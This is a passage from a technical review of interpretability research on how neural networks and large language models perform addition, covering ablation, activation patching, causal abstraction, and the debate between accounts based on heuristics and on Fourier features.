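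The evidence covers transformers and ordinary networks with one to four layers. Replacing hidden units with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. With a modulus of 66, the networks favoured frequencies that divide it, which fits the researchers' initial expectation that networks would use the exact theorem when the modulus was composite. But many networks learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't divide the modulus, and the units for both kinds behaved alike.

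The analogy with the theorem is loose when the modulus is prime. In the exact version, knowing that the remainder modulo 3 is 1 leaves four candidates, and the second remainder is needed to identify the right one. With a prime modulus, the right answer already scores highest using a single frequency, and adding more frequencies only widens its lead over the other answers.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to the hidden units at one frequency formed a filled disc, with two directions accounting for over 99% of the variation. A network that adds the two points, as a Pizza does, should produce a disc, while a Clock should produce a circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with equal attention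 and those with learned attention again looked almost the same. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

If so, the hidden units in these networks supply the nonlinear step, and attention does not do the multiplying. Zhong and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this, because they measured how the outputs respond, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at an earlier stage. Two networks can have the same kind of representation at one stage and still process it differently afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network failed on numbers that were nearly opposite each other, but the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the numbers.

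Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include in describing it. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. At that level, the Clock and the Pizza may well be the same, since both turn numbers into waves and score highest the answer where the waves agree. We need the more detailed description to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

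We can say that these networks learned a computation without settling this dispute. On every account, training produced the frequencies, and the network combines *a* and *b* in a nonlinear way that no linear model can match. The ablations show that at least Nanda and colleagues' transformer depends on the result of that combination. The dispute matters more for narrower claims, such as the claim that attention multiplies the numbers.

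More importantly, these methods may not cover every network that succeeds. Among Zhong and colleagues' transformers with perfect test accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. But the test for circularity was strict, and McCracken and colleagues' results suggest that many networks that failed it may still use waves in their hidden units.

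## Can ablation and patching mislead?

Nanda and colleagues already had a formula for the directions they removed from their transformer, so they knew what the network had lost. With large language models, researchers usually remove a part and then try to work out what it does. A drop in accuracy shows that the model needs the part for the tested inputs, but not what the part computes. If accuracy stays the same, another part may be compensating.

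### What a fall in accuracy shows

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, removed parts of Llama 3 8B while it added three numbers. They used 99 sums that the intact model got right, so its accuracy started at 1.000. To choose the parts, they began with a circuit that Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) reported in *All for One*. A circuit is a small set of components that can do a task without the rest of the model. In this one, attention heads in a few middle layers bring the numbers to the last token, and later layers do the sum there.

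Khan and colleagues also used a method called the logit lens, running each part's output directly through the model's output layer to see which answers it favoured. The table covers six of the ten parts. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

| Part removed | Accuracy afterwards | What the part seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | 0.192 | Brings the first number to the last token |
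| Layer 15, head 13 | 0.374 | Brings the second number |
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.747 | Brings the third number |
| Layer 20, feed-forward block | 0.737 | Combines information about all three |
| Layer 29, feed-forward block | 1.000 | Favours the right answer |
| Layer 28, head 18 | 1.000 | Favours the right answer |

The largest fall in accuracy came from a head that seems only to move information about one number. The feed-forward block in layer 20 and head 3 in layer 15 had almost the same effect on accuracy, although they do different things.

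When Khan and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of the layer 20 block, the right answer was among the top five predictions on only 5% of the sums, and they found no sign of the total of any two of the numbers. But when they patched in the block's activations from a sum with one number changed, the model gave that sum's answer about a quarter of the time, whichever number they had changed. The block therefore carries information about all three numbers, and the model uses that information. Khan and colleagues call the block a builder of arithmetic features, but their evidence doesn't show what those features are.

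Head 18 in layer 28 was misleading in the opposite direction. It looked important because the logit lens ranked the right answer first on 22% of the sums and among the top three on 45%, but removing the head did no harm. Khan and colleagues asked AI agents to explain the circuit. One, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, described seven of the ten parts wrongly, often because it treated signals like this as evidence of a part's effect.

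A network may use a part even if removing that part alone does no harm. Two other heads can also bring the third number to the last token. Removing one of them alone lowered accuracy only to 0.980, and removing the other alone had no effect, so testing heads one at a time would have made both look unimportant. But removing head 3 alone lowered accuracy to 0.747, removing the first of the other two as well lowered it to 0.414, and removing all three lowered it to 0.121. The separate losses add up to about 0.27, while the joint loss is 0.88.

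### What should replace the missing activations?

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed activations. Researchers can use zeros, the average activations over many inputs, or the activations from another input chosen at random (resampling).

The carry circuit with two hidden units shows how much this choice can matter. It finds the digit to write down by adding the two input digits and subtracting ten times the difference between the hidden units. That difference should be 1 for the 45 digit pairs that produce a carry and 0 for the other 55.

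| Replacement for the two units | Difference between them | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 55% |
| Mean over all pairs | 0.45 | 0% |
| Values from a random pair | 0 or 1 | 50.5% on average |

Replacing the two units' activations with their means makes the circuit subtract 4.5 from every total, so its answer is never right. If the activations are instead resampled from another pair, the answer is right when both pairs produce a carry or neither does, which has a probability of 0.45² + 0.55², or about 0.5. The same two units can therefore seem to matter for every sum or for only about half of them, depending on the replacement method.

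Setting a part's output to zero can also exaggerate its importance. Suppose a head adds 3 to every total and a later layer subtracts 3. Zeroing the head's output makes every answer wrong, although the head carries no information about the numbers. Replacing the output with its mean changes nothing, because the output is always the same.

Zeroing the layer 20 block made the model get 26 of the 99 sums wrong. Context-aware mean ablation, a method from *All for One* that aims to remove only what is specific to the input, made it get 19 wrong. Some of the errors from zeroing may therefore have come from removing something the block supplies on every sum.

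Resampling uses activations that the part produces on other inputs, although they may never occur alongside the activations in the rest of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that resampling ablation and activation patching are two names for the same kind of intervention. Its advantage is that a hypothesis about the part can predict which wrong answers the network will give. For example, if the carry units receive their values from 4 + 5, which has no carry, while the circuit processes 7 + 5, the circuit should write 2 instead of 12.

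### Comparing with random parts

Removing almost anything from a network may do some damage, so researchers also remove random parts of the same size for comparison. Maltoni and Ferrara, for instance, did this with random directions and showed that the number of directions removed couldn't explain the collapse in accuracy.

But parts of equal size can hold very different amounts of variation. In Kumar and colleagues' test of causal use, for example, random directions hold so little of the variation that any direction with a lot of it may seem important by comparison, whatever it represents. A stricter control would remove random directions that hold as much variation as the ones under study.

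Researchers can also keep a circuit and ablate everything outside it. If the model still behaves as before, they call the circuit faithful. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. They mixed addition with a task that requires remembering which object is in which box, then looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored a circuit 1 if it did as well as the full model and 0 if it did no better than an ablated model.

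| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both tasks mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit passes both tests, but 98% of its connections come from the two separate circuits, and only 28% belong to both. A high score therefore shows that the circuit is enough for the task, but not that the model handles every example in the same way, even when all the examples are sums.

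### Swapping an intermediate value

An ablation tests whether answers get worse. Researchers can test whether a network follows a particular algorithm by changing one intermediate value and predicting the new answer. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain this with a network that adds three digits.

Suppose the network computes (*a* + *b*) + *c* in two steps. An experimenter records the activations that supposedly hold *a* + *b* while the network processes 4 + 5 + 6, then inserts them while it processes 1 + 2 + 3. If the activations do hold *a* + *b*, the answer should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If they held only *a*, it would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they held the whole total, it would be 15.

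The experimenter repeats this for many pairs of sums. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. If all these swaps, and all swaps of *c*, have the predicted effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that intervening on a step of the algorithm has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

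However, the answer would also be 12 if the activations held *a* and *b* separately, because the swap would replace both. A successful swap therefore shows that these activations control what *a* and *b* contribute to the answer, but neither a swap nor a linear probe shows that the network has already added them.

The problem appears in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* by Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025). They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested whether each layer held the separate numbers, the sum of any two, or the total. The test for the total gave a perfect score in every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. Those layers passed because swapping in information about all three numbers from another sum was enough to produce that sum's answer.

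The failed swaps were more informative. The researchers could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11, so the network had combined the numbers somewhere in between. In those middle layers, no two-number sum passed fully, although *a* + *b* did better than the other two. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs.

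### Can any network match any algorithm?

Researchers rarely know in advance which activations hold an intermediate value. Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activations so that swapping some of the rotated coordinates has the predicted effect as often as possible. The rotation is an alignment map, a reversible translation between the network's activations and new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. Because researchers train this map to make the network match the algorithm, the map could perform part of the computation they attribute to the network.

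Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as written sums are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
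- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The sum (*a* + *b*) + *c* shows roughly why a match then exists. Since every input has its own activations, a map can relabel those for 1 + 2 + 3 as "first sum 3, everything else from 1 + 2 + 3". Swapping in 9 gives "first sum 9, everything else from 1 + 2 + 3", a label that no real input has. The map can translate this label into any unused activations, including ones that make the network answer 12. The swap then succeeds even if the network never computes *a* + *b*, because the map has done the arithmetic.

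The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made of small reversible neural networks. One task was to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both pairs. On this task, their most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in a small network with random weights.

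The other task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to Pythia language models, even ones with random weights. They also succeeded with partly trained models that couldn't yet do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

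The theorem also covers arithmetic if its assumptions hold. The most important one to check is that different inputs produce different activations. A layer that kept only the total would have the same activations for 7 + 5 and 4 + 8, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Real networks rarely discard that much information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always produce different activations for different inputs, if the activations have unlimited precision.

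The experimental scores are harder to apply to arithmetic. Both tasks offer a choice between two answers, so a map only has to learn to switch the network's output from one to the other. For sums, it would have to learn to produce many different answers, which may be harder. Still, a high score for an addition algorithm is weak evidence unless the same kind of map does much worse on an untrained network.

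### Are linear maps safe?

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly when the model had learned the task. Linear maps can still capture the circular representations in networks that add with waves, because a rotation can pick out the plane in which a circle lies. But the restriction assumes that the network stores each variable in its own set of directions, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their preference for linear maps.

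Patching even a single direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes an illusion that can arise when researchers patch only part of an activation. Suppose one direction, *u*, is 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there isn't, but no later layer uses it. Changing another direction, *w*, would change the answer, but *w* is always 0, so the network never uses *u* to set it.

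An input without a carry has (*u*, *w*) = (−1, 0), and an input with a carry has (1, 0). Suppose we patch the diagonal direction, halfway between *u* and *w*, from the second input into the first. The two inputs differ by √2 along the diagonal, so the patch adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 1). Since *w* is now 1, the answer changes, and it looks as if the network stores the carry along the diagonal.

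Patching both coordinates completely would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. We should therefore be suspicious when patching a direction has more effect than patching the whole activation that contains it.

Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't prove that a patch is misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this exchange and extends the original concern. It shows that a linear map can also connect two directions that the model does use, but for unrelated purposes, where one separates groups of inputs and the other steers the output. The paper proves that such a map exists if the groups are far enough apart along the first direction, relative to the spread within each group and the distance to be moved along the second. Under stricter conditions,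 the result also holds for rotations.

Their example from arithmetic is the carry in two-digit addition. The sum 18 + 11 has no carry, so inserting its carry value into 27 + 64 = 91 should change the answer to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find such a carry in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers also allowed a linear transformation of just two coordinates after the rotation, the swaps worked well on sums they had held back from training.

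They then removed the two-dimensional subspace they had found with the map. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random two-dimensional subspaces. Nearly half of all pairs of units digits produce a carry, so a model that relied on this subspace for carrying should have made far more errors. They add that the model might compensate for the loss, as the backup heads do in Khan and colleagues' circuit.

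The geometry is also evidence against the subspace encoding a real carry. Within the subspace, one direction separated sums with and without a carry, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. The same kind of map could make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry never does. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

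### Complexity and prediction

Another reply to the theorem is to penalize complex maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even at the random starting weights. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. How simple a map can be and still score well after training is therefore more informative than the best score any map can reach. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies another layer, and researchers who use probes have never settled this question either.

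Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion but question its importance. In their view, a network implements every algorithm that one can map onto it, in the minimal sense that the map gives real control over the network's answers. But they deny that every such map explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that were not used to find the map.

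When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names in the sentence task and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. For arithmetic, an experimenter could fit a map on sums that leave out certain numbers, then test it on swaps between sums that contain them. A map that had only learned to produce the right answers for particular inputs should fail.

A test on new inputs can miss a false result if those inputs are too similar to the original ones. The false carry subspace in Llama 3.1 8B passed a test on unseen two-digit sums because its two directions worked the same way for those sums. If the model used this subspace to carry, removing it should harm the model's answers to sums with a carry and leave its other answers unchanged, but removing it did not have this effect.

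## Do large language models add by an algorithm or by many shortcuts?

A large language model's accuracy on new sums is hard to interpret because nobody can be sure that the sums are new. Nikankin and colleagues tested numbers from 0 to 300, which form 90,601 pairs, and many of these may appear in training data drawn from much of the internet. Llama 3's encoding also makes addition easier, because every whole number up to 999 has its own token. This amounts to a one-hot encoding, so a linear classifier could in principle add these numbers perfectly. Researchers have therefore examined what happens inside the models when they answer without written working.

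### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations. They didn't fine-tune the models on arithmetic or put worked examples in the prompts. Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 97% on addition, 96% on subtraction, 84% on multiplication and 92% on division. GPT-J's accuracy on addition was only 23%. They analyzed each model's circuit using only sums that the model answered correctly.

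The circuit in Llama 3 8B was found by activation patching, applied to one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. Six heads were enough for addition, and 20 for multiplication. The six include the two heads that, in Khan and colleagues' circuit, bring the first and second numbers to the last token. From about layer 16 of 32, feed-forward blocks at the last token raise the score of the right answer.

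When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. They measured performance as the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, rescaled so that 0 means a fully ablated model. This only approximates accuracy, because the ratio can be close to 1 even when a wrong answer scores slightly higher.

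They then looked at single neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, which can raise the scores of particular answers. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep the circuit working, or 3,200 neurons across the second half of the model. The researchers identified five types of heuristic by plotting when each neuron was active.

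| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies between two limits | The answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number leaves a certain remainder | An operand leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | A number has certain digits in certain places | The answer has a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | In subtraction, this favours the answer 0 |
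| Several results | The answer belongs to a small set (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

A program then assigned heuristics to neurons. If a heuristic covered 1,000 sums, for example, the program took the 1,000 sums that activated the neuron most and checked whether at least 60% of them fit the heuristic. For heuristics about the answer, it also took into account which answers the neuron promoted. It found at least one heuristic for 91% of the neurons.

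Two ablations link these neurons to accuracy. In the first, the researchers set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. Accuracy on sums that fit the heuristic fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and by less on other sums. In the second, they took each sum in turn and removed the neurons whose heuristics fitted it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't fit. The first effect is smaller because several heuristics support each answer, and the others still do when one is removed.

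Nikankin and colleagues argue that the model does not memorise individual sums, because each neuron responds to a pattern that many sums share. They also argue that it does not use an algorithm, because they found no single procedure, only many separate rules that each raise the right answer's score a little, and because the model still makes mistakes, which an algorithm would not. The argument from mistakes is weaker, because a model that ran an algorithm with noisy activations would make them too.

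In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics.

The researchers also followed Pythia 6.9B through training, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and at each checkpoint they accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an older mechanism. However, the analysis starts after the model had learned arithmetic, so it can't show how the ability began.

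A heuristic's label describes when a neuron is active, but not how the information reaches it. For example, a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 depends on the sum of the last digits modulo 10, so an earlier part of the network must have done a nonlinear step.

### Numbers as a set of waves

Other researchers explain this step with the waves that small networks use for modular addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) concluded that a language model fine-tuned on addition uses slow waves for the approximate size of the answer and fast waves for details such as whether it is odd or even. A model trained on addition from random weights used only the slow waves and was less accurate. Giving such a model pretrained number embeddings restored its performance, so part of the ability came from an encoding of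 numbers learned from ordinary text.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves matter but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. They also point out that fine-tuning on arithmetic may have changed the model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided that problem by studying GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. They describe each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line represents size, and each circle represents a remainder. They propose that the models combine the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*, much as the Clock method does in small networks.

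They tested the helix by patching fitted versions of it into the models, and compared it with three alternatives: circles without the line, a polynomial curve, and the directions in which the activations vary most. Patching in the helix gave the best control over the answers. This is better evidence than a good visual fit, but it depends on which alternatives are tested. When Kumar and colleagues also allowed a ribbon or a torus, one of those usually fitted best. A model could also represent numbers on a helix but add them in some other way.

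### One addition module for sums, days and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the step where Llama 3.1 8B combines the two numbers it is adding. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100. Months repeat after 12, so the model might plausibly add them by rotating around a circle of 12 months.

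Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle at the token that names the month. But at the last token, where it must produce the answer, probes found such a circle only from around layer 22. By then the model had already combined the two inputs.

The researchers located that step with distributed alignment search, which swaps small trained subspaces between questions. Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, they could swap the month or the number of months separately, with more than 95% success. Just after the block, success in swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. As in Pîslar and colleagues' experiments, the evidence comes from the failed swaps, which suggest that the block combined the inputs.

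For ordinary addition, swapping an operand just before the same block succeeded only about 60% of the time, so the model may start combining the operands earlier.

To find out what the block produces, Feucht and colleagues patched activations between tasks. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month for 14. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it answered 14. Month questions with totals of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. A circle of 12 months would put 9 and 21 at the same point, so at this stage the model has the total before wrapping. It later converts that total into a month.

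Many of the model's mistakes arise in the conversion. The table gives the model's accuracy when the number added is at most twice the length of the cycle.

| Question | No wrap-round | Wrap-round | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% | 65.3% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% | 70.8% |

Even when the model gave the wrong month, patching its activations into a sum produced the correct total in 63% of cases. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for instance, it could compute 10 + 20 = 30 and still fail to convert 30 to June. Testing only the final answers would not have revealed this ability to add.

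The researchers selected 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose outputs point strongly into the subspace for the sum. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the layer's other neurons instead lowered accuracy only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. All but one of the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

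The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 6 + 8, for example, one group computes that the answer is even, and another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through a smooth function. In questions about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one sum for the starting point and the other for the number added, so they multiply the two, which a linear model cannot do.

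### Do the later layers use the circles?

Feucht and colleagues also steered the model by changing the position of its activations on the circles. They trained probes to find the circles using only ordinary sums, then used the probes' directions to set a new total in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, changing the total for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The model's answers generally followed the new total.

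But the steering worked only when the researchers made the circles ten times larger than they naturally are. They say this suggests that these features may not fully override later computation. Goodfire, the company behind the research, presents the steering as causal evidence in its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, but a footnote describes the story as "compelling, but incomplete". Steering at ten times the normal size shows that later layers can read these directions as a number, but not how much those layers normally rely on them. The swaps between tasks used activations of natural size but replaced whole trained subspaces, not just the circles.

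In a narrower test, *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) trained a subspace that controls the answer, then ranked its directions by how closely they matched the waves. The 11 closest directions recovered about 84% of the subspace's effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 23% in Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model that reads and writes numbers digit by digit. Steering with the waves themselves made the intended number the top answer in 52% of trials in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance.

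The 84% is weaker evidence than it seems, because those 11 directions are the most wave-like part of the subspace, yet even in Llama their overlap with the waves averaged only 13%. The waves matter in Llama 3.1 8B, but they probably don't account for everything that later layers use, and they explain much less about Gemma.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B's answers about months by correcting its circles. The model got 36.3% right when they extended the questions to totals of up to 96. They then trained a small set of added weights to move the circles for the month and the number of months closer to their ideal shape, without training on any answers. This raised accuracy to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from training directly on the answers.

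Blurred circles explain only some of the errors. When Todd and colleagues copied the sharper circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most during training recovered most of the improvement. The training had therefore also changed something outside the circles, and that change improved accuracy more. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that the model often gets the right total but converts it into the wrong month.

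### Can many shortcuts make up a method?

Much of the apparent conflict between the two main accounts lies in how they describe the neurons. A neuron that follows a wave of period 2 or 5 is active for certain remainders, so Nikankin and colleagues' program would label it a remainder heuristic. They classify remainders modulo 10 as digit patterns, which would cover the waves of period 10.

Simple rules can also determine every answer if there are enough of them. Suppose a model has one rule for each possible last digit and one for each range of ten numbers, such as 150 to 159. For sums up to 999, that makes 10 + 100 = 110 rules. Only 158 both ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 159. If every rule is exact, they give the right answer for all 500,500 pairs of numbers with sums up to 999. Each rule could be seen as a shortcut, but together they form a general method for numbers of this size.

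The rules differ in how hard they are to compute. Checking whether a sum lies between 150 and 159 takes two thresholds on *a* + *b*, but finding its last digit requires modular addition. Calling both rules heuristics hides this difference. The analysis of the 28 neurons in layer 18 is an attempt to explain the harder task, finding the last digit.

The two groups may also have studied different stages of the same process. Nikankin and colleagues show four example neurons for addition. The two in layers 16 and 17 respond to the operands, while the two in layer 31 respond to the answer. If layer 18 adds the numbers, neurons in layer 31 only have to turn the total into a token. Four neurons are too few to establish this, and one of the subtraction neurons in layer 16 already responds to a pattern in the answer. The models also differed, as one group mainly used Llama 3 8B and the other Llama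 3.1 8B.

The waves explain some errors that a list of heuristics would not. When Feucht and colleagues moved a total of 14 from a question about months into a sum, the model sometimes answered 114. They suggest that questions about months never require the hundreds digit. We would also expect this error from the waves' periods, because 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The straight line in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix would separate the two numbers.

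Removing the two neurons with period 2 made the model favour neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity, because the wave of period 2 helps the right answer outscore them. If all six waves counted equally, the right answer would score 6 and its neighbours about 3.06. Without the wave of period 2, the scores would be 5 and 4.06, so the lead would shrink by two thirds. But removing independent "the answer is even" and "the answer is odd" heuristics would have a similar effect, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the accounts.

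The accounts disagree about how organised the neurons are. Nikankin and colleagues describe unrelated rules whose effects happen to add up. In Feucht and colleagues' account, neurons with the same period work as a group, and their combined output points to the right position on a circle. This is closer to a procedure, though an approximate one with a limited range. Unlike the column method taught in school, it finds several remainders of the total in parallel.

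### New formats

If a model used separate shortcuts for each way of writing a sum, studying how it adds in one format would tell us little about how it adds in another. A shared adder should work in any format from which the model can extract the two numbers. Three studies from 2026 test parts of this prediction.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, short word problems and Python code. For each format, they used patching to find the most important neurons in each later layer, then selected the neurons shared by all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only these shared neurons in the later feed-forward blocks preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction. Removing them reduced performance far more than removing the same number of random neurons.

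The researchers then took problems that the model got wrong when they were written in symbols but solved when they were written as code or as word problems, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

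They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures occur because the circuit is in a different state. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Both runs have the same correct answer, and these neurons may already carry it by the later layers. Copying them could therefore correct the error, whatever its cause, by supplying the finished answer.

The neurons don't have exactly the same role in every format either. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% received identical sets of heuristic labels in all three formats, although the figure for addition was 53.9% and the sets usually overlapped. Of the 2,304 labels that the shared addition neurons received for symbols, 79% concern the answer rather than the operands. One would expect this if many of the shared neurons help write an answer the model has already worked out.

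Sharing neurons also doesn't make a model equally good in every format. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three models, solved 21% of 2,520 multiplication problems when they were written in symbols, 48% when they were in words and 73% when they were in code. A test in one format can therefore badly underestimate what a model can do.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, asked whether arithmetic has its own circuit or shares one with language. They used ten tasks and five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections that mattered most and tested whether this circuit could also support the other tasks. A score of 1 means the circuit did as well as the full model, and 0 means it did no better than a run on an altered input with a different answer. The table shows how well several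 circuits supported sums such as 2 × 12 + 3.

| Task used to find the circuit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Writing out a sum in words without solving it | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Naming a category, such as "flower" for roses | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The circuits for sums in digits and in words are almost interchangeable, as we would expect if both used a shared adder. The circuit for sums was of little use for language, scoring below 0.1 at naming categories in both models. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits.

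The transfer from language to arithmetic makes that conclusion less clear. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for naming categories performed more than half as well on sums as the arithmetic circuit. The arithmetic circuit reproduced only about 60% of the full model's performance, so neither circuit is complete. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may serve many tasks, perhaps by moving information to where the model uses it. If so, a small part of the circuit may distinguish arithmetic from language, and in Llama that part could plausibly be the 28 neurons in layer 18.

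Juan and colleagues looked at what happens after the calculation. They gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as pictures. In layer 43 of 48, they trained a 22-dimensional subspace for each combination of operation and format. Swapping a subspace's contents between two problems made the model write the other problem's answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

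When a subspace trained on addition was used for subtraction, or the reverse, it had 77% of the effect of a subspace trained for that operation. When a subspace was transferred between text and pictures for the same operation, it had only 53% of the effect, but this rose to 91% after the researchers rotated and rescaled the activations to align the two. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way in text and pictures, but along different directions.

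Part of each subspace has almost no influence on the digit the model is about to write, but determines the one after it. When the researchers changed this part from 52 to 57, for example, the model still wrote 5 first. Across such pairs, the next digit matched the swapped-in number in 77.6% of cases. The model has therefore computed the whole answer before it writes the first digit. This doesn't show how it added, since the same arrangement appears when the model only has to repeat a number.

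### Larger numbers

All three accounts leave open what happens with much larger numbers. A bag of heuristics should fail wherever no neurons cover the numbers involved. Circles repeat, so they could in principle handle numbers of any size, but circles whose periods divide 100 give only the last two digits. The model would need something else for the other digits, such as the line in the helix or more circles.

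The questions about months test this only for totals up to 96. Todd and colleagues trained on totals up to 24 and tested on larger ones. The gains were largest for totals up to 36, but there were also gains above that. Even if the model trained on answers got every question up to 36 right, its overall accuracy of 71.9% means it got at least 58% of the questions from 37 to 96 right, against about 8% for guessing. Training on small totals therefore taught it something that also applies to larger ones, though not a reliable rule.

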